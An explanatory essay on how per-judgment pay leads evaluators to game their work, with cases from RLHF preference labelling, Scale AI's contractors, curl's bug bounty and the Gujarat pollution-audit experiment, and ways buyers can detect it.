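# Gaming by paid evaluators: how pay per judgment distorts feedback and how to detect it

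## Why payment per judgment can reward the wrong thing

Many organisations buy judgments. A company that trains chatbots pays people to read two answers and pick the better one. A software project pays strangers for reports of security flaws, and a factory pays an outside firm to certify that its emissions meet a legal limit. The evaluator is the person, firm or AI model that gives the verdict, and the buyer is the party that relies on it. The buyer usually pays for the verdict, but in the factory example the buyer is the regulator, which relies on a certificate that the factory paid for.

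Gaming means earning the payment in ways that do not produce the quality the buyer wanted. An evaluator who picks answers at random to finish more judgments is gaming, and so is an inspector who passes a dirty factory to keep the client.

Paid judging for AI training has become a large business. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Futurism describes one of these contractors, a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips.

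### What the buyer gets

For chatbots the basic unit is the preference comparison. An evaluator sees a prompt and two candidate answers and marks which answer is better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out how developers use these marks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, which gives every answer a number r. The gap between two numbers predicts which answer people would prefer:

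P(people prefer answer 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the reward model scores the first answer 1 point higher than the second, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will pick the first. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. With either method, the chatbot can pick up habits that many evaluators share, good or bad.

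Buyers also pay for written critiques of answers, ratings of how harmful an output is, and audits of factories, accounts or software. Buyers can count all of these, so the obvious contract is a piece rate, a fixed payment for each judgment or finding. Faster work then earns more per hour. In a feature for The Verge, excerpted by Longreads, the journalist Josh Dzieza writes that AI trainers with some luck and the right expertise can make decent money if they move fast and satisfy "each platform's unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

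### Hidden effort

The buyer of a comparison sees only the evaluator's final mark, so a mark that took four minutes of reading looks the same as one decided by a coin flip. Economists call this moral hazard, which *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines as the problem that arises when an action is costly to take and others observe it imperfectly. A skilled evaluator who does not bother to read is an example. Adverse selection is a different problem, in which the hidden fact is what the other party is like before the deal begins. It occurs when a buyer unknowingly hires someone unable to judge the material, and in that case a bonus for trying harder will not help much.

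Buyers of preference comparisons often can't check them against a ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the evaluator, because two careful people may simply like different answers. The finished chatbot is also a late and noisy guide to any one person's work, as Liu and colleagues point out, because developers pool that person's labels with those of many others and often with AI-generated data. That leaves mostly an honour code or cumbersome checking by experts, which is how *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice.

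Expert checking is expensive because each checked item reveals little about an evaluator's care when opinion is closely divided. If the public would split 55 to 45 between two answers, a careful evaluator sides with the majority 55% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three of their four preference datasets, it would take 100 to 500 checked items to tell a fully careful evaluator from one whose care had dropped below a set level, even with an ideal test that used the true split of opinion on every item. The fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, would need far fewer. A weekly check on someone who delivers 1,000 comparisons a week could therefore take several hundred expert judgments. A company that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, though their work would also need checking. The several-hundred figure assumes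 close calls and a fresh verdict on each person every week. A buyer who builds up evidence over months, or picks clearer items for the check, needs fewer expert judgments.

AI assistance makes the problem worse. Many labelling platforms now show the evaluator an AI model's suggested answer, and the easiest strategy is to submit it unchanged. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives the chance that the submitted answer is right as 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the chance that the suggestion is wrong and q is the chance that the evaluator catches the error. If the AI errs on 5% of items, perfect vigilance raises accuracy from 95% to 100%, so a buyer who pays $1 for each right answer is offering only five cents per item for that vigilance. The paper proves that under any payment linear in measured accuracy, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort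 grows at least in proportion to 1/p, so it rises as the AI improves. Nonlinear formulas can slow this growth but cannot stop it as long as pay depends on accuracy alone.

### Goodhart's law and the multitask argument

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. McIntyre (2000) relays the explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new kinds of assets. If the authorities restrict one measure of money, business can move into forms that the measure leaves out. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whom FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* quotes: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Similarly, the number of judgments a person completes is a fair measure of useful work as long as nobody is paid per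 judgment.

The adage is often right, but it doesn't explain why or when the measure fails. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes one mechanism. In its model, a worker splits effort among several tasks at a private cost. The employer sees only noisy signals of this effort and pays a fixed sum plus a rate on each signal. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task to maximise pay minus cost. In the version the paper relies on most, the cost depends only on the total attention the worker spends. Moving an hour from one task to another then leaves the cost unchanged, so the worker spends it on whichever task earns more. If volume is easy to measure and quality is not, paying a rate on volume leads the worker to shift attention away from quality.

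An evaluator has to get through the queue and read the answers. The buyer's software can count completed judgments exactly, but it can hardly measure the reading.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentives should be on every other activity that competes with it for the worker's time. The best contract can be a flat wage, even when the employer has a good measure of one output. They had in mind a dispute of the time over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching writing skills and encouraging curiosity in order to drill what the tests covered. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her classes to improve her own rating.

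They add that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for whatever competes with it. A buyer who can't reward care can still stop rewarding speed, for instance by capping the number of paid judgments per hour. The weakness of a flat wage is that it relies on workers to do a decent job without extra pay. An evaluator paid by the hour has no reason to hurry, but can also spread a few twenty-second guesses over the whole hour.

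### A worked example

Suppose evaluators earn $0.50 per comparison. Using invented but plausible times, an evaluator who reads carefully for four minutes per comparison finishes 15 an hour and earns $7.50. One who guesses in twenty seconds finishes 180 and earns $90. Suppose also that careful answers are right 85% of the time and guesses 50%, where "right" means the answer most people would choose after reading both.

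Most people will fall somewhere between the two. Liu and colleagues model this with one number, η, the probability that the evaluator treats an item with care. On every other item the answer is a coin flip. Call η the attention share. Accuracy is then

0.85η + 0.50(1 − η) = 0.50 + 0.35η

and the average time per item is 20 + 220η seconds.

| Attention share | Accuracy | Comparisons per hour | Evaluator earns per hour | Buyer pays per comparison | Buyer pays per careful comparison |
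|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 15 | $7.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 80% | 78% | 18 | $9.18 | $0.50 | $0.63 |
| 50% | 67.5% | 28 | $13.85 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 20% | 57% | 56 | $28.13 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| 0% | 50% | 180 | $90.00 | $0.50 | none delivered |

The buyer pays the same price per comparison however carefully the evaluator reads, so the buyer can't tell from the invoice when an evaluator is skimping. An evaluator who skips the reading on a fifth of the items earns only $1.68 more an hour. One who stops reading altogether earns twelve times as much as a careful reader, though even a crude check would detect a problem in that case. Careful readers earn $7.50 an hour and may well leave for other work, so the rate also changes who is left in the pool.

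Paying only for right answers does not fix this. The guesser still gets 90 right in an hour and earns $45, while the careful reader earns about $6.40.

Guesses make a reward model underestimate how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In the earlier example, 73% of people prefer the first answer and the true gap in r is 1. If evaluators read half their items and guess on the rest, only 62% of the labels favor the first answer. The model still ranks the two answers correctly, but it learns a gap of 0.47. More data can make up for some of this, but halving the share of items that evaluators read also halves the margin over a coin flip, and it then takes at least four times as many comparisons to detect that margin equally clearly.

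Treating shortcuts as coin flips is optimistic, because coin flips favour neither answer, while real shortcuts tend to favour one kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common errors in preference data that longer answers look more helpful and that people prefer fluent wrong answers. An evaluator who picks the longer answer without reading either may well score above 50%, and so look better than someone guessing, while training the reward model to favour length. More comparisons from the same evaluator only strengthen that bias.

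### Volume and flattery

The evaluator in the example makes too many judgments with too little care. Something similar happened when the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer program, offered cash for reports of security flaws and received many that described no real flaw.

An evaluator can also read everything carefully and still favour whoever controls the next payment. The standard case of this flattery is an auditor chosen and paid by the audited firm, as pollution auditors were in the Indian state of Gujarat before an experiment changed the rules. Checks on effort can miss flattery because an evaluator who always favours the client gives the same answer when asked twice, and several flatterers with the same client will agree with one another. Tests of care and weaker rewards for speed discourage evaluators from rushing to increase volume, but to address flattery the buyer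 has to change who selects the evaluator, who pays, and whether the next job depends on the verdict. Some cases need both kinds of remedy, since an inspector who writes a plausible pass without visiting the plant saves effort and also pleases the client.

Evaluators may flatter the buyer. In 2022, OpenAI hired evaluators for InstructGPT, a project that trained its language models on human feedback. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), it screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, and tended to turn away those who agreed less than 75% of the time. The rule made sense for that project because the researchers wrote openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But if a buyer wants to learn what the public thinks, or whether a system is safe, the same rule would select evaluators who are good at guessing what the buyer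 already believes.

### Fatigue, lack of skill and honest disagreement

Poor labels don't prove that evaluators are gaming the system. Liu and colleagues assume that evaluators mean no harm, and name exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes of bad work. They also cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but those rates combine errors from all causes.

The worked example shows how hard it is to tell why an evaluator makes errors. An evaluator with 78% accuracy may be a capable one who guesses on a fifth of the items, one who reads every item and is right 78% of the time, or one who scores 85% in the morning and 71% when tired in the afternoon. Better incentives might fix the guessing, but the second evaluator needs training or easier material, and the third needs shorter shifts. A buyer who withholds pay from all three treats the second and third unfairly and probably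 won't get better labels from them.

Disagreement is harder still, because the evaluator may not be wrong. Some evaluators want detail where others find it wordy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to distinguish three kinds of answer. Some express a real and stable preference. Others express a preference constructed on the spot, which shifts with wording and order. The rest are non-attitudes, where the person has no opinion and answers only because an answer is required. Even a conscientious evaluator may have no reason to prefer one of two replies to a routine greeting, and must guess if the buyer provides no "no preference" button.

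In tests on two datasets of human ratings, removing the evaluators with the most inconsistent answers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. That is a large effect for a cleaning step that many buyers would regard as routine. The verdicts after cleaning are not necessarily better, since people who waver on hard questions may have good reasons.

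Checking evaluators for consistency can also miss an ambiguous question. One evaluator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each will give the same answers next week, but they will keep disagreeing with one another however carefully they read. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a fault in the question, to be fixed by rewriting the instructions.

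## How pay per item brought volume without quality in two programmes

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hired contractors to help train Google's chatbot and, by several accounts, paid many of them for nonsense. The curl project was more careful, paying strangers for reports of security flaws only after its own maintainers had confirmed the flaws, but it still received a flood of worthless reports.

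### Scale AI's work for Google

Sam Blum first reported the Scale story in *Inc.* magazine in 2025, using the company's internal documents and interviews with former contractors. His summary, carried in Techmeme's *Internal docs*, describes "spammy behavior" by unqualified contractors. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* retells the story in more detail. The project was called Bulba Experts, after a code name for Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. Scale was supposed to staff it with experts in the relevant fields, and the work often required advanced degrees.

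Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents class as spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The last item refers to chatbot reasoning submitted where Google wanted an expert's own. Anyone who opens the file can spot gibberish, but it takes a specialist to catch wrong information in a specialist field, and fluent chatbot reasoning may well get past even a careful reviewer.

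Former contractors told Inc. how spammers got paid. A queue manager at Remotasks, a platform that Scale owns, said that clients asked for contributors with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees. The team that assigned contributors to projects once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's group, who then spammed every task. There were too few reviewers to track them down, and those who were caught could return by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Another former contributor recalled that there was "no authentication at the beginning" (Inc., quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025).

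Some invented numbers help show why reviewers fell behind. Suppose a contributor can paste in a chatbot's answer in one minute and a reviewer needs four minutes to judge it. Keeping up with one such contributor takes four reviewers, and keeping up with 800 takes 3,200, so reading everything was impractical. Reading five items from each of the 800 would take one person about 270 hours, roughly seven weeks of work, and five items are plenty to identify someone who writes gibberish. But identifying them achieves little if they are back the next day.

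Scale's own countermeasures were cruder. In memos, it called for turning away or removing all contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban excludes careful workers along with spammers, and workers can evade it with a VPN. Scale also advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect chatbot text.

It is less clear how much piece rates were to blame for this. Sacra's investor research, *From Scale to Specialist Infrastructure*, describes a large contractor base "paid per task through Remotasks", but Landymore does not give the pay terms for Bulba itself. Hourly pay would probably have slowed the spam without stopping it. The former contractors describe a company that did too little checking of submitted work before paying for it.

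Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story contained too many inaccuracies to keep track of, and that the company had "clear safeguards" to detect and remove spam before anything went to customers. Both accounts could be largely true, because Osborne was talking about what reached Google, and the contractors mostly about what Scale accepted and paid for. If the filters worked, Scale wasted its own money but Google got usable data. Scale could probably filter out gibberish easily enough, but it is harder to see how it reliably caught wrong answers in specialist fields when it was short of reviewers and did not check credentials. Neither side gives a figure for how much bad work got through.

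### curl's bug bounty

A bug bounty is an open offer of money for reports of security flaws. curl is a natural candidate for one because it is so widely used. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure* (2026), counting phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Most of what follows is one maintainer's account, taken from Stenberg's own posts, though he has published his counts along the way.

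The curl bug bounty opened in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes. A confirmed low-severity flaw earned about $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, the programme had identified 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000 by the time it closed.

For five years it worked well. In October 2024 Stenberg called it "an absolute and undisputed success". Of the 477 reports to that date, 73 were real vulnerabilities (about 15%) and another 92 were ordinary bugs. The other two thirds were mostly worthless, but the team could usually dismiss a bad report in a few minutes. But he also warned, "The better crap we get, the worse the problem gets." A long, good-looking report that is wrong can take hours to disprove.

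Reports of that kind soon became very easy to write. The table combines the yearly counts in Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 28 November 2025 with his figures for the following spring from *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and *The pressure*. Dividing his numbers gives the monthly rates and the last column.

| Period | Reward on offer | Reports per month | Confirmed share | Reports per confirmed vulnerability |
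|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | 7 | Almost 13% | About 8 |
| January to late November 2025 | Yes | 13 | Below 6% | At least 17 |
| Spring 2026 | No | Over 30 | 15–16% | 6 or 7 |

In his closing post, Stenberg says the share of reports that were real findings fell from above 15% in the earlier years combined to below 5% in 2025. The number of real findings changed little between 2024 and 2025, from about 11 to about 8, while the number of other reports rose from about 75 to more than 130.

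People usually blame the bad reports on "AI slop", meaning junk that a chatbot wrote and nobody checked. Stenberg labelled 28 of the 140 reports in 2025 as slop, a fifth of the total, up from six the year before. He counted conservatively and suspected that many of the other bad reports also relied on AI advice that the senders had hidden, because he could not otherwise explain "why security researchers have become so stupid this year".

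Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. When 15% of reports are real, the team spends 10 to 80 person-hours for each vulnerability it confirms, and at 5% it spends 30 to 240. The upper figures are too high for an average because the team still handled the worst reports quickly, but the threefold increase holds if the typical report takes as long as before. Most of the team worked on curl part-time, some for perhaps three hours a week, so a single false report could use up all the time a volunteer had that week.

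In one report from May 2025, the submitter claimed to have found a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol behind the web. The report included a demonstration and the output of a debugging session. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg found that the function named in the report did not exist in curl and that the debugging session was fake. He said he had wasted far too much time on it.

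### Why paying only for confirmed findings did not stop the flood

Paying only for confirmed reports protects the buyer's money but does much less to protect the buyer's time. If the reward is A, the chance of confirmation is p and preparing the report costs the sender c, sending it pays off on average whenever p × A is greater than c, so the break-even chance is c/A.

If the sender's time is worth $10 an hour, studying the code for 20 hours takes $200 worth of time, and the report needs a 40% chance of being right for the $500 reward to cover it. A chatbot report that takes five minutes uses 83 cents' worth and needs a chance of only about one in 600. The maintainers' hours don't affect this calculation because the sender doesn't pay for them. A larger reward lowers the break-even chance further. Brockmeier reports that curl offered up to $10,000 for a critical flaw. Stenberg called this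 a "pipe dream" and said it was why every report was labelled critical.

For years the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded pool, had paid curl's rewards and given the project 20% of the money for each bounty. The project therefore gained money with every payout, but people spent unbilled evenings on the programme.

The team tried other ways to deter false reports. HackerOne lowers a sender's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but a newcomer has no reputation to lose and can open another account. Bans failed for the same reason. Brockmeier writes that a form asking senders to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Public ridicule helped somewhat.

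An entry fee would have changed the break-even chance much more. In the example, a $10 deposit, returned for a confirmed flaw, raises it from one in 600 to about one in 47. Stenberg rejected the idea because handling international payments and disputes would add work, and because a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. These objections are reasonable for a volunteer project, but a company that buys judgments from contractors it already pays could overcome them more easily.

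Some of the senders weren't gaming the programme. Stenberg thought many of them sincerely believed they were helping. For such a person, p in the formula is whatever the chatbot has led them to expect, perhaps 80% or 90%, so the report looks worth sending even at a considerable cost. Losing a deposit for the first time might lower that expectation. Removing the reward would not necessarily stop them, as Stenberg said before he removed it.

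### After the money stopped

In *A future off HackerOne?* (August 2025), Stenberg proposed that the project first leave HackerOne, then drop the reward if that did not help enough, and then perhaps ask for a deposit. He suspected that dropping the reward "won't change things much". Taking these steps one at a time would have given at least a rough idea of what each achieved. Instead, the project took the first two together, ending the bounty on 31 January 2026 and moving its reports to GitHub, where it keeps its code.

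The first signs supported his doubts. On 4 February he posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference, though he had only four days of evidence. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flood had "dried out substantially" by around the end of the month. He wondered whether the move to GitHub was partly responsible, because senders might not yet know where to send their reports.

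On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne because GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports. It still offered no money, yet the volume of reports climbed to about double the 2025 rate, and *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026 put it at one report every 20 hours. This suggests that the reward had not been the main reason people submitted reports. The junk did not return with the volume. The confirmed share was back at 15 to 16%, and a larger share of the rest pointed to real bugs.

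The end of the bounty could explain why the junk went away, but not why so many good reports arrived. Better AI tools could explain both. Stenberg found that almost every report now involved AI and that most were of very high quality. When he asked on social media whether other open-source projects saw the same trend, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. The poll was informal, and people who had noticed a change were probably the most likely to answer. Still, changes to curl's bounty could not have improved the reports that Firefox received.

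Comparison with other paid programmes also suggests that money alone does not explain the rise in reports to curl. HackerOne gave the curl team figures for similar open-source projects over the four quarters before the bounty closed. Ruby, Node and Rails were all paying for findings, yet their volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg still suspected that the reward was a big part of the explanation, but admitted that he did not know why curl suffered more than the others. Node has since paused its own bounty, but Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* attributes this to the end of its outside funding. Brockmeier notes that an audience member at Stenberg's talk in Brussels described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never offered a bounty.

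But submissions to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. That same month, curl, which was no longer paying for reports, stopped receiving much junk. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April over a "massive increase of low-quality reports". Since people could use much the same AI tools everywhere, the contrast suggests that rewards were still attracting junk. HackerOne's totals are evidence against this, however. Its submissions rose 76% in the year to March while the share of real vulnerabilities held at about 25%, according to figures relayed by AI Directory.

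Money probably drew some of the bad reports to curl, but nobody can say how many. Much stronger evidence shows that a report produced in minutes could take a team hours to check, whatever the sender's motive.

That gap became harder to manage as the reports improved, because a good report needs a patch and a public advisory as well as a verdict. In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and he later called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 22 confirmed flaws were waiting for a single October release. Even a buyer who eliminates gaming still has to pay for checking, and for more of it if the number of good findings grows.

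### Warning signs in the volume of work

Fairly ordinary records would have shown that something was wrong in both programmes, although each kind of record misses some problems.

The easiest thing to track is how much each evaluator delivers. In the earlier example, which used invented times, a careful reader finishes 15 preference comparisons an hour and a guesser 180. A buyer who knows roughly how long honest work takes can look more closely at anyone who is far too fast. This would probably have picked out someone who pasted chatbot text into Scale's tasks all day. It would have been less useful to curl, where the trouble came from many different senders, and it might have cast suspicion on the project's best contributor, Harry Sintonen. He earned 25 of the 69 rewards that curl had paid by October 2024, more than three times as many as anyone else. High volume is therefore a good reason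 to read some of a person's work before deciding whether to withhold their pay.

For curl, the confirmed share was the most telling number, but it takes a fair amount of data to interpret. At the 2024 rate of about 21 reports a quarter, if 15% of reports are real in the long run, about one quarter in six will still have one confirmed vulnerability or none by chance. By early July 2025 the team had seen roughly 50 reports that year, of which about 5% were real. Chance alone would produce a result that bad only about 4% of the time, so the team had decent evidence of a decline by the summer, half a year before it closed the bounty. Stenberg later dated the start of the decline to the second half of 2024, which includes the month when he declared the programme a success.

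The confirmed share also depends on what the buyer counts as a vulnerability. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an AI service that curl had signed up for, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, or 11%, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. That is a lower share than in the bounty's good years, but curl had since raised its standard for a vulnerability, and another 36 of the reports described genuine bugs that fell short of it. Only four (9%) were worthless, compared with about 65% of reports in the bounty's first five and a half years. Recording "wrong" and "right but minor" separately is useful because only the first points to careless or dishonest work. For preference comparisons, the nearest substitute for the confirmed share is the share of judgments that an expert reviewer accepts.

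When a review backlog grows, work is arriving faster than anyone can check it, and the buyer must either pay for unread items or make people wait. The former queue manager's complaint about too few reviewers at Scale is an example. But a short queue doesn't prove that reviewers are coping well. In spring 2025 Stenberg, posting as bagder, announced in *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in* that curl had no open reports. The team kept the queue short by working harder. In one December week, twelve reports arrived on HackerOne and the team confirmed none of them. Good reports came in too, some by email, and Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2025 that he felt he had done nothing but handle reports all week.

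Hours of checking measure the workload better than the length of the queue does. Suppose a report takes four person-hours to check and Stenberg's six colleagues can each spare three hours a week, or 18 hours in total. They can handle two reports a week, which take eight hours. Twelve reports take 48 hours, which leaves 30 hours of checking for Stenberg.

Someone who comes back under a new name starts with a clean history, which undermines all of these records. A buyer can track how much of the total work, and how much of the rejected work, comes from accounts less than about a month old. Stenberg's list of what he wanted from a reporting system included a minimum account age and limits on how often a person can submit. These measures would also slow down honest newcomers, and they wouldn't catch someone using another person's established account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*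 found people advertising such accounts for Remotasks and Outlier, its sister platform at Scale. In a related arrangement, the owner of a European or American account hires someone in another country to do the work, and the two split the wage.

Stricter identity checks, the obvious response, intrude on all workers, including careful ones. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe over Outlier's screen monitoring and biometric checks. Popular AI (2026) reports in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* that Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses these practices and that contributors agree to them.

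## Favourable verdicts when the judged party pays the evaluator

Auditors paid by the factories they judge gain from a reputation for leniency, because a factory that gets a failing report can hire a different auditor the next year. The best evidence on how much this matters, and whether a buyer can fix it, comes from the experiment with Gujarat's pollution audits.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's most polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollutants, and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the rules for auditors. Audit teams needed qualified members and a new certificate every two years,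 and could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports risked losing their certificates. Even so, the regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

The regulator did act when it had evidence it trusted. In the year before the experiment, it cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and had utilities disconnected at about a tenth. But it reviewed the audit reports as little more than a formality.

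Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A lottery put about half of them under a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010, while the rest carried on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
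- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings it would cover.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

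The colleges never audited plants of this class themselves, so they had no clients among them to please. The accuracy score was fairly crude because it averaged the differences across six water and three air pollutants, so an auditor who read one pollutant too high and another too low could still score close to zero.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know their readings might be checked. The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges' for all pollutants pooled. The percentages follow from the paper's regression estimates.

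| | Old system, auditors | Old system, re-measured | New system, auditors | New system, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the old system, the auditors passed 85% of readings when only 56% should have passed, so an estimated 29% of all readings were false passes. The new system reduced that rate by roughly 80%, to about 5%.

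Day-to-day variation in pollution could explain a single mismatch between an auditor's reading and a college's, but it should make auditors' readings too high about as often as too low, and these were mostly too low. Cleaning up for the auditor's visit can't account for most of the difference either, because plants under both systems knew the date in advance, and false passes nearly disappeared under the new one.

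About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, made the largest cuts. More truthful reports could change what the plants did because the regulator was already willing to act on evidence. Where nobody acts on a bad report, the same reform might make reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

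### The same auditors under both systems

The improvement remained when the researchers compared each audit firm's reports for its assigned plants with its own reports for paying clients. They could make this comparison because some firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. It removes any lasting difference in honesty between firms, so the improvement cannot be explained just by the new system attracting more honest firms. However, a firm with several teams could in principle have sent its best people to the plants where their work might be checked.

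A buyer is unlikely to solve the problem by replacing auditors, because a new firm hired on the old terms has the same reasons to be lenient. Many auditors would apparently do honest work if they didn't lose the client by doing so.

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant. With checks but no random assignment, auditors could still win clients by being known for leniency. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. This reasoning about incentives is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Duflo and colleagues also offer non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay improved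 reports further in the second year.

The higher fee does not seem to have simply bought the auditors' loyalty. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit under the new system than in the old market, but travel and sampling cost an estimated 26,000 rupees. An auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them would therefore have made slightly less profit on average. Some may have hoped for more such work later, although the experiment lasted only two years.

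Copying the whole package is expensive for a buyer. The fixed fee alone was nearly twice the 24,000 rupees that plants reported paying on average under the old system, and the return visits cost extra. The experiment doesn't show which parts to drop if a buyer can afford only some of them.

### Readings that cluster just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting in Gujarat was in the readings for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gas. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit, and 7% above it. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

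An auditor who wants to pass a dirty plant has good reason to report a number in this range, since a very low reading might look suspicious. More surprisingly, the auditors also reported too few very clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that cost may explain this, because an auditor has to take a proper sample to document a very low reading but can write down a narrow pass for free. Bunching of this kind can therefore be a sign of skipped work as well as favourable reporting.

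Readings can also bunch just below the limit for innocent reasons. A factory may clean up just enough to pass, or a regulator may set the limit where most factories can barely meet it. In both cases the re-measured readings would also cluster just below the limit. In Gujarat they did not, which rules out both explanations there. A buyer who has only the evaluators' numbers can't rule them out and should treat bunching as a reason to re-measure some of the work.

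When the distortion is this large, the buyer can detect it with little data. Suppose one audit team reports on 15 plants, the most that the rules allow, and 11 of its readings fall just below the limit. If the true share of plants in that range is 19% and the plants vary independently, chance would produce 11 or more such readings less than once in 100,000 times. Seven out of 15 is weaker evidence, because chance would produce seven or more about once in 70 times. A buyer who used seven as the threshold and screened 40 honest teams would have about an even chance of flagging at least one of them.

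The method needs a threshold that matters to the judged party and a score with finer steps than pass or fail. It would suit a safety rating on which a chatbot must score 80 out of 100 before its developer can release it, provided there are many such ratings. But once evaluators know that the buyer looks for bunching, they can spread their invented scores more widely, and then only re-measurement will catch them.

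### Prices below the cost of the work

The low price of audits was a warning sign that anyone could have checked before the first report arrived. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said reports could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, estimated from the regulator's own sampling charges. At the average price, an auditor who did everything the rules required would have lost money on most plants.

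Competition drove the price this low. If the plant and the auditor have agreed on the result beforehand, taking samples wastes money, and an auditor who skips them can undercut one who doesn't. Honest auditors then have to match a price that doesn't cover their costs or leave the market.

Buyers of other judgments can make a similar calculation. Suppose a careful preference comparison takes four minutes and qualified people charge $30 an hour. The reading alone costs $2, so a vendor who sells finished comparisons for 50 cents is probably not paying anyone to read for four minutes. The vendor may have found cheaper people or a faster method, and a buyer can reasonably ask which. Some efficient auditors in Gujarat may likewise have worked for less than the regulator's charges would suggest. A price above cost does not guarantee honest work, since an auditor can take the higher fee and still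 invent the readings.

### Credit ratings

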